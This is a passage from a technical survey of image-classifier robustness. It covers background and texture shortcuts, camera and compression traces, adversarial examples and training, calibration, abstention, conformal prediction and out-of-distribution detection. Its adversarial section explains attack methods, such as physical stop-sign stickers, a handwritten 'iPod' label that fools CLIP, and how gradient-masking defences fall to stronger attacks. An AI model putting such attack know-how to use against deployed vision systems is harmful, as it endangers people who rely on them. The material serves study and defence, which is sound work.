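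Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture, using categories that people could recognise from one cue alone. Its score depends on how high the correct category ranks among all the model's answers. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture preference on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The result depends partly on the choice of ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

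The suppression test also has weaknesses. Shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet, and these may cause errors even in a network that doesn't rely on the original arrangement. Smoothing leaves some texture behind. Modern training often uses augmentations that hide or mix parts of images, which could make a model less sensitive to shuffling.

The evidence suggests that older networks depended heavily on small local details, including both contours and surface patterns, and that newer training has reduced this dependence. The claim that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture is therefore too strong.

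### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to separate from objects than textures are. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona studied photographs from camera traps, which stay in one place and so record nearly the same background each time. Classifiers did well on new photographs from places in their training data, but much worse on photographs from other places. Familiar backgrounds probably also explain part of the smaller drop in performance in the later WILDS camera-trap test.

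CounterAnimals tests for background shortcuts that models learn from captioned web images. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal on ImageNet's list and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate in an easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate in a hard group. They kept only animals for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between the two backgrounds.

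That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The drop in its average accuracy, from 67.1% to 37.0%, is large partly because the same model was used to choose the groups. But every other CLIP model in the study also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

Waterbirds is an older test that pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water and land, so the bird looks the same whatever the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for a large CLIP model on this test. When they cut out the bird and put it on plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 96.0%. This measures the background's influence but is not a practical method, because they used the correct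 label to select the right object. With automatic selection, accuracy rose only to 86.8%.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

Rubinstein and colleagues tried the same cut-outs on CounterAnimals. For the large CLIP model, removing the backgrounds shrank the gap between the easy and hard groups from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap remained, so the photographs in the hard group were evidently harder in other ways too. For instance, a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing.

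AlphaCLIP, a related model, takes the object's outline as an extra input. Its gap shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2 with outlines. This is weaker evidence against background reliance, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) raised a different objection by examining individual errors. Their method divides a picture into regions of similar patches, blocks each region in turn and measures how much the image's match with the predicted category name falls. They count an error as background-driven if the regions whose blocking lowers the match most lie mainly outside the object. Only about 7% of a CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimals met this definition, and the share differed little between the easy and hard groups. About 60% were confusions between similar animals, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah.

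These categories can overlap. If the labels "jaguar" and "cheetah" have nearly equal scores, an unusual background could determine which scores higher, even though the animal's coat accounts for most of both scores. The method would then count the error as a confusion between similar animals, so 7% may understate the background's role.

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a test that keeps the object and changes its surroundings. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. The CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. It hardly changed for some categories but fell by more than 50 points for others.

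This is the strongest evidence here that surroundings matter, because each comparison starts from the same object. But the editing model may have altered the object or left unnatural details. The CLIP model misclassified 47.8% of the edited pictures, and only 15.6% of those errors met the team's definition of background-driven. That is about 7 pictures in 100, too few to explain a drop of nearly 24 points. The rest must come from editing damage or subtler effects of the background.

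Shrinking the object reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the share of errors caused by the background to 33.9%. A smaller object covers fewer image patches, so more of the information in the embedding comes from the background.

Background pixels can matter a great deal for particular categories. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to the background features of loggerhead turtle pictures, and accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1% for ResNet-50 and from 84.6% to 30.8% for a CLIP model. The turtles were an example of a known shortcut, so these figures are not typical of all categories.

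These experiments show that backgrounds affect accuracy, sometimes severely, but a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself measure that effect. For CounterAnimals, the most direct estimate comes from the grey cut-outs and is that backgrounds account for about 6.5 of the 15 points.

### Traces of cameras and compression

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, leaves faint patterns in the pixels. Resizing and sharpening also leave traces, as do the camera model, aperture and exposure time. Stojnić and colleagues investigated why encoders pick up these traces and whether the traces affect the category a model chooses.

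The traces that camera and compression settings leave in an image can correlate with what the image shows. In about 40 million LAION images with recorded camera settings, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. ImageNet's categories also differ in their compression settings, but only weakly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.047 for the 1,000-category set and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. Even so, models trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

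That comparison does not prove the cause, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. The team therefore created the correlation artificially:

1. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet category.
2. They recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise.
3. They trained a new ResNet-50 at each level of probability, from no correlation to a perfect one.
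4. They tested whether the finished embeddings revealed the compression setting, and whether compression changed the predicted category.

To measure how compression affects predictions, the researchers gave each test picture the category of the labelled examples with the most similar embeddings. In one run, the examples from the correct category had the same compression as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. A model that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both runs.

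The more strongly category correlated with compression in the training pictures, the more the two runs differed. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on the original test pictures, but accuracy rose when the test pictures had the same correlation. An ordinary test set drawn from the same source as the training pictures would therefore have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

Models trained with the compression shortcut also became better at detecting resizing and camera brands, so they had learned to use faint pixel patterns in general. In a normally trained ResNet-50, the early layers detected compression and the later layers partly discarded that information. When compression was strongly correlated with the labels in training, the later layers kept it.

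In a second experiment, which used captions and natural camera settings, the team trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. The sets were chosen so that the link between subject and camera settings was weak, typical or strong. Models trained on the set with the strong link were the most easily misled by a change of camera type and the worst at recognising categories. It was less clear whether their embeddings revealed more about the camera settings.

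The effect is modest under ordinary conditions. For a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet pictures, unfavourable compression changed accuracy by 2.7 points and unfavourable resizing by 4.2. But a change of camera or software can affect every picture in a system at once, and a person checking them would notice nothing unusual.

These traces may also explain part of the accuracy lost on drawings and distorted photographs. Training with more blur, colour changes and greyscale pictures made ResNet-50 less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0%. The same augmentations reduce reliance on colour and fine texture, so the lower sensitivity to the traces may account for only part of the gain.

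The models trained on strong compression correlations were better at telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs, because they were sensitive to faint patterns that help distinguish the two.

### What larger models and captions change

Larger models handle unusual backgrounds better. Wang and colleagues used CounterAnimals to test encoders that differed in size and training data. In the table, ViT-B is the smallest vision transformer and ViT-bigG is the largest. DataComp is a web collection filtered more strictly than LAION.

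| Encoder | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 400 million LAION captions | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B | 2 billion LAION captions | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L | 2 billion LAION captions | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG | 2 billion LAION captions | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L | 1 billion DataComp captions | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
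| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Training ViT-B on five times as many LAION images made almost no difference, because a larger collection from the same source repeats the same correlations. Better filtering helped ViT-L more than the extra images helped ViT-B, even with half as many images.

Studies usually find that caption training makes models more robust than ImageNet labels do. The last row seems to contradict this, but Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the hard backgrounds, so the test targets CLIP's shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) used a different set of misleading pictures, including examples of 50 known ImageNet shortcuts, and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers. Caption training appears to replace some shortcuts with others. CLIP did worse than the linear classifiers, however, when category names were ambiguous or pictures contained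 misleading text.

Captions do not mark which pixels belong to the object, so snow can become part of what CLIP matches with "polar bear". *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) tested how well CLIP could locate the objects it named. On a scale where 100% means that predicted and true regions match exactly, CLIP scored 16.4%. A version with different initial training for the encoder and a different way of combining image patches scored 50.8%.

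More descriptive captions may not solve this either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which 80% of each category shared a background colour. The models failed when the colours changed, even if the training captions named the background colour separately from the object.

Larger models still rely partly on the background. On COVAR's pictures of shrunken objects, ViT-bigG was 33.5% accurate, compared with 25.0% for the small CLIP model, but the background still caused about a third of its errors. Training method seems to matter more than size for sensitivity to camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues found that caption-trained encoders were among the most sensitive, and that the DINO family, which learns from images alone, was less so. The DINO encoders were still somewhat sensitive because they learn to match two crops of one photograph, and the crops' shared camera and compression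 help them do it.

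## Can an image be altered on purpose so that the model errs?

Camera traces and unusual backgrounds mislead classifiers by accident, but people can also mislead them on purpose, often with changes too small to notice. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) publicly ranks classifiers by how well they withstand such attacks. It lists an ordinary ResNet-50 that names 76.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but none when an attacking program can adjust each photograph slightly.

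### How large a change counts

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the model errs. The answer is only an error if the correct label stays the same, so researchers limit the size of the change. The most common rule limits the change δ to each colour value in the image:

|δ| ≤ ε for every colour value

For ImageNet, ε is usually 4/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so each value can change by up to four levels. Another rule limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

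Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack testers have found within the limit.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple model detects king penguins by multiplying each colour value in a picture by a weight and adding up the results to get a score. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. One penguin photograph gets a score of 3, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.95.

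Moving one colour value by a single level changes the score by only 0.00004. But if every value moves one level in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 5.9

The score falls to −2.9 and the probability to 0.05. One-level changes in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this linear explanation. The limit on the change to each value stays the same however many values there are, but the combined effect of the changes on the score grows with the number of values. For a linear model, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the length of the smallest change that reaches the point where the answer flips. This length is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. In the penguin example, that is 3 ÷ 3.88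 = 0.77, or about half a level per colour value.

The explanation assumes that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly close to any given picture. Small steps calculated on that assumption do change the networks' answers, as *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the directions that lead to adversarial examples than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable at all. The assumption is therefore wrong as stated, although many small changes can still add up in a nonlinear model.

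### Patterns that people do not perceive

The linear explanation does not say why networks learn weights that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the weights respond to real patterns in the data. They treat a feature as a function f that gives a number for each image, and use a label y of +1 or −1 for two categories:

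- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image.

A useful feature that fails the robustness test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds, just as it rewards shortcuts.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories:

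1. They altered each training picture slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different category.
2. They gave the picture that wrong category as its new label, so a picture that people see as a dog might have the label "cat".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified the unaltered photographs well, although every label in its training set looked wrong to people. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new category. Separately trained networks learn many of the same patterns, so an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

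A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is less convincing. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, and reported that ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with a limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly against attacks, and they found that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features.

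Crawford and colleagues also showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. They made altered pictures that fooled one network but not four others trained in the same way from different random starting points. After these pictures were randomly cropped, mirrored, rotated and changed in colour, the attacked network classified about 86% of them correctly again, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. Very small changes tended to exploit quirks, and larger ones shared features. These findings are compatible with those of Ilyas and colleagues, who had allowed for other causes.

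Researchers still disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should also help with kinds of learning other than the labelled training that revealed it.

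A more general explanation is that adversarial examples result from ordinary errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that, for one artificial dataset, any model with even a small error rate must have errors close to most inputs. This is unproven for photographs.

### Stickers, patches and written words

An attacker who can't edit the image file can change the scene instead, for example with stickers or printed patches. These exceed the usual limits on alterations because they are visible to people and can change a small area of the image by any amount. The stickers and patches have to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and after printing and photography have shifted their colours.

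In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier then gave the wrong answer they had chosen in all the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had designed the stickers for that classifier, which is a much easier target than an unknown commercial system.

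Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but most did not work on other systems, and overall success was far lower than the academic results suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign once they have recognised it, so hiding the sign fails if the system recognises it even once.

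Written words can mislead models trained on captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. CLIP learned from web images in which visible words often match the caption, so reading them helped during training.

Text in an image can also mislead a model when no attacker is involved. *From What to How* audited several CLIP models and found more than 220 recurring failures, with text in the image one of the four main causes. Larger models were misled less often. Describing each category with a phrase such as "an image of a …" was particularly effective against misleading text.

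### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over the parameters: sum over all images of [maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

For each training image, a program searches for the allowed change that raises the current model's loss the most. It then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on that altered image. The program repeats both steps throughout training, with a new search each time because the worst change depends on the current parameters.

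In the penguin model, the worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When ε is 4/255, the score drops by 23.6, far more than the original score of 3. Adversarial training would therefore favour a few strong signals over thousands of weak ones. This makes the model harder to fool, but it also discards weak signals that help on unaltered pictures.

The repeated searches make training 3 to 30 times slower. To save computation, Wang and colleagues trained mostly on small images using a quick search, then briefly on full-size images using a more thorough one. This let them train a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images.

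### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

The table shows results for a limit of 4/255. The first four rows come from RobustBench and the last from Wang and colleagues, who used the same standard set of attacks.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | Ordinary and adversarial networks combined | 81.5% | 58.5% |
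| Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | Adversarial | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ViT-g (2024) | Adversarial, over a billion images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Even for ViT-g, the attacks turned about 15% of its correct answers into errors.

Models built to resist deliberate alterations are usually less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 such ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found that their accuracy on unaltered images was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. The differences ranged from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The ordinary models' scores came from older training recipes, and newer recipes score higher, so the true gap may be larger.

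Robustness to small changes also does not make a model categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two models always gave different answers, but no model was consistently closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among people.

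### Why many early defences failed

Most attacks use the slope of the loss to find which way to change each colour value. Some defences made this slope zero, random or otherwise uninformative, so these attacks failed and the model looked robust. But changes that made the model err still existed, and better attacks found them.

RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, include several such cases. k-Winners-Take-All, a method published in 2020, has a robust accuracy of 18.5% under the standard attacks and 7.4% under stronger ones. Two other published defences fell to 0.28% and 0.00%. A 2018 model that used adversarial training still scores 44.0%.

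Croce and colleagues now generally exclude defences that rely on randomness, hide the slope or run their own search for each image. They also invite researchers to design attacks for particular models, because a standard set of attacks can miss a weakness. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers added adversarial examples made for the model it was based on. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate that a new attack can lower.

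### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee that covers future attacks too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

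R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and p must be above 0.5. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely, so a large majority can't become a minority. With noise of 0.5 and a 90% majority, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 when colour values run from 0 to 1.

This is a small distance. Moving every colour value in a 224-by-224 picture by 4/255 gives a change of length 6.1, nearly ten times as long. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of test images against changes shorter than 0.5. The program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same, whether or not it is right.

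### When attacks matter in practice

For many uses, ordinary changes in the images are probably a greater danger than deliberate attacks. An attacker needs a motive, some knowledge of the model and control over what it receives, and may have an easier method, such as covering a stop sign so that a car misses it. A new camera or bad weather can affect every picture without anyone intending harm.

Adversarial training, which prepares a model for attacks, can make it less accurate in ordinary conditions such as fog. In a small test by Croce and colleagues on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did improve average accuracy across all the types of distortion in that test set, so its effect depends on the conditions in which a model is used.

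Deliberate errors are a greater concern when someone gains from them, as with a forged identity document, a banned image or a concealed weapon. Suppose a scanner misses 1% of weapons. If the misses are random, a smuggler has a 1% chance of getting through. But a smuggler who learns which weapons the scanner misses can bring one of those every time, and the 99% average offers no protection. The smuggler also has no reason to keep within the 4/255 limit, so high robust accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence that the scanner is secure.

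## Does a model's confidence show when it is wrong?

Low confidence is a useful warning of error on images like the training data, where wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. A simple correction can also bring confidence on these images close to actual accuracy. On unfamiliar images, confidence often stays high while accuracy falls. Confidence is least useful for objects that belong to none of the model's categories but closely resemble one of them.

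### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a classifier names the objects in 1,000 photographs:

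| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to 0.075, which is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of images × |accuracy − average confidence|)

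This classifier is overconfident in every bin. Its average confidence is 80.5% and its accuracy is 73%.

Calibration error depends partly on the choice of bins, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable. A low calibration error also does not mean that confidence distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. A classifier that is right 73% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.73 has zero calibration error, but its confidence cannot be used to find the wrong answers.

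### Temperature scaling

The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before the softmax:

probability of a category = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all categories

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and rooster normally give "dog" a probability of 0.67. A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37, so the probability of "dog" falls to 0.51. The answer is still "dog", because dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect, and at 0.5 the probability of "dog" rises to 0.87.

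Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images kept out of training. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut a 152-layer ResNet's calibration error on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did no better. One, which mixes the scores of all the categories, has so many parameters that fitting it did not converge for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

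### From overconfidence to underconfidence

The networks of 2017 were overconfident, and larger ones were more so. Guo and colleagues suggested that this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose.

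By 2021 the trend appeared to have ended. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 models and found that vision transformers were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier networks. Pretraining on more images did not explain the better calibration. For one ResNet design, the calibration error after temperature scaling was about 0.018 whether pretraining used 1.3 million images or 300 million. The team suspected that the networks' design was responsible.

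Some later models are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, classified 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly but had a calibration error of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of only 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. The study did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the design, the pretraining data or the heavier augmentation.

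Distribution shift usually lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence, so an underconfident model can become better calibrated as its images get worse. Temperature scaling on ordinary images removes the underconfidence, so it can make calibration worse on the degraded images that occur in real use. For EVA, another of the newer models, it raised the calibration error by 0.034 on the most heavily distorted images.

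These results do not hold for every kind of image. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the same kinds of network on medical images, the convolutional networks were the best calibrated. On distorted skin images, every network's calibration worsened along with its accuracy. Calibration generally depends on the model and the images, so a developer has to measure it for each use.

### Declining to answer

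Confidence becomes practical when a system uses it to abstain. The simplest rule accepts every answer whose confidence is above a threshold and refers the rest to a person. Applied to the 1,000 photographs in the first table, different thresholds give these results:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 77% |
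| No threshold | 100% | 73% |

Plotting accuracy against coverage, the share of images the classifier answers, at every threshold gives a curve. With a good confidence measure, accuracy stays high until coverage is nearly complete. No threshold helps the classifier whose confidence is always 0.73, because each threshold accepts either all of its answers or none.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, proved that the highest softmax probability is the best possible measure for this purpose if it equals the true chance of being right for every image. That is a much stronger condition than a low calibration error, which only requires confidence to match accuracy on average within each bin. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error but did not bring the curve closer to the ideal one, because it changes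 the confidence values but hardly affects which images have the lowest.

A confidence threshold that worked on a small test may have done so by chance. If a classifier makes no errors on 30 accepted test images, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate on accepted images is at most 9.5%. With 300 accepted images and no errors, that limit falls to 1%. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used such limits to choose thresholds for a small network that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. The limits were made stricter because the study compared 315 possible rules. The target was an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the best rule accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.1% of the accepted answers were wrong.

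The rule used entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the categories. Adding the image's distance from typical examples made the rule worse at finding errors. These results come from one training run on ten easy categories. The guarantee holds only if future images come from the same population as the 1,000 images.

### Fabric photographs from an archive

In *From Benchmark to Deployment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to name 14 types of fabric, such as jersey, twill and satin. About 29% of the original test photographs were exact copies of training photographs. These copies had inflated the accuracy from 86% to 91%, so the team first rebuilt the test without them.

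On ordinary photographs, the classifier was 85.5% accurate with a calibration error of 0.037. The study set a penalty of 5 for confusing two major families, such as knitted and woven fabrics, 1 for a mistake within a family and 0.5 for a human check. Abstaining on the least certain 21% of samples and referring them to people reduced the average penalty per sample from 0.342 to 0.188.

On archive photographs, which had measuring rulers at the edges and unfamiliar framing, accuracy was 58.0% and the calibration error was 0.158. To be right on 95% of the answers it accepted, the system could accept only 1.6% of the photographs, or about 47 of 2,928. The archive test covered only seven of the fabric types, so the fall from 85.5% does not measure the effect of the change in photographs alone, but the system's confidence was clearly almost useless for deciding which answers to accept.

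Two changes helped a great deal:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.0% | 0.158 | 1.6% |
| Stronger changes of scale and framing in training | 64.0% | 0.087 | 7.4% |
| The same, plus averaging over three central crops in use | 72.8% | 0.028 | 32.7% |

The crops cover 80%, 65% and 50% of the frame, so the centre of the fabric has more influence than the rulers. Even then, two thirds of the photographs would go to a person. A company would also need labelled archive photographs to find the threshold that gives 95% accuracy, and it would not have them when a new archive arrives.

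### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty by returning a set of categories instead of a single one. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated, and needs only some labelled images that played no part in training. Here is the calculation for nine such images and a target of 80%:

1. For each image, subtract the probability of the correct category from 1. Suppose the results, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85.
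2. Multiply the number of images plus one by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The cut-off is the eighth number, 0.70.
3. For a new image, include every category for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.70. These are the categories with a probability of at least 0.30.

An image with probabilities of 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for rooster gets the set {dog}. One with 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 gets {dog, cat}. The guarantee is:

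probability that the set contains the correct category ≥ 80%

If the new image comes from the same source as the nine, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 8/10 probability of falling in one of the first eight places, and in those cases the set includes the correct category.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the nine labelled ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A shift in the kind of images breaks this assumption. Suppose a new camera takes blurrier pictures, and the numbers for ten of them are 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. Only five are at or below the cut-off of 0.70, so the sets contain the right category half the time instead of 80%. The program would not report this drop, because it has no correct categories to check the new sets against.

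Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all images. A system's sets could include the right answer for 80% of images overall while nearly always omitting a rare species when it appears. If the object belongs to no listed category, no set can contain the right answer.

### Detecting objects outside the list

A separate family of methods tries to recognise such objects by computing a number for each image and rejecting the image if the number is on the wrong side of a threshold. Three such numbers are common.

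**Maximum probability** rejects images when the classifier's confidence is low. It fails on an image of a toaster whose scores are −8, −9 and −10, because the classifier still labels it "dog" with a confidence of 0.67.

**Energy** keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = −log(sum of exp(score) over all categories)

It is −2.4 for the dog, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, and 7.6 for the toaster. Any threshold between those values would accept the dog and reject the toaster.

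To measure **distance in embedding space**, a program averages the training embeddings for each category and finds how far the new image's embedding is from the nearest average. This doesn't use the scores. The Mahalanobis version divides the distance in each direction by how much embeddings normally vary in that direction. If they typically vary by 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a distance of 2 counts as 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second.

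*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors of these and related kinds. It set each threshold so that the system accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then counted how many outside pictures the system also accepted. The table gives the results for EVA-02, the study's most accurate classifier, paired with the best detector for each set.

| Test set | What it contains | Outside pictures wrongly accepted |
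|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Plants unlike ImageNet's categories | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied objects | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Objects that people checked against ImageNet's list | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Categories close to ImageNet's | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near misses from ImageNet itself | 65.0% |

According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), SSB-hard takes its 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21k collection. Some of the older sets contain a few objects that are on ImageNet's list, which makes the error rates on those sets look worse than they are. However, choosing the best detector for each set makes all the results look too good, since a user cannot know in advance what kind of unfamiliar object will appear.

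### Why near misses are hardest

The last set in the table consists of 655 pictures that ImageNet's labellers put in the wrong category because the right one was not on the list. One picture of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, was labelled "electric ray". Every classifier trained on ImageNet's labels wrongly accepted at least 64.4% of these pictures.

All three methods fail on near misses for the same reason. Training rewards an encoder for separating the listed categories from each other, but not for separating them from unlisted relatives. An Adélie penguin has most of the features that distinguish a king penguin from everything else on the list, so its "king penguin" score is high, its energy is low and its embedding lies close to the average for king penguins. These 655 pictures are also an extreme case, because they had already fooled people.

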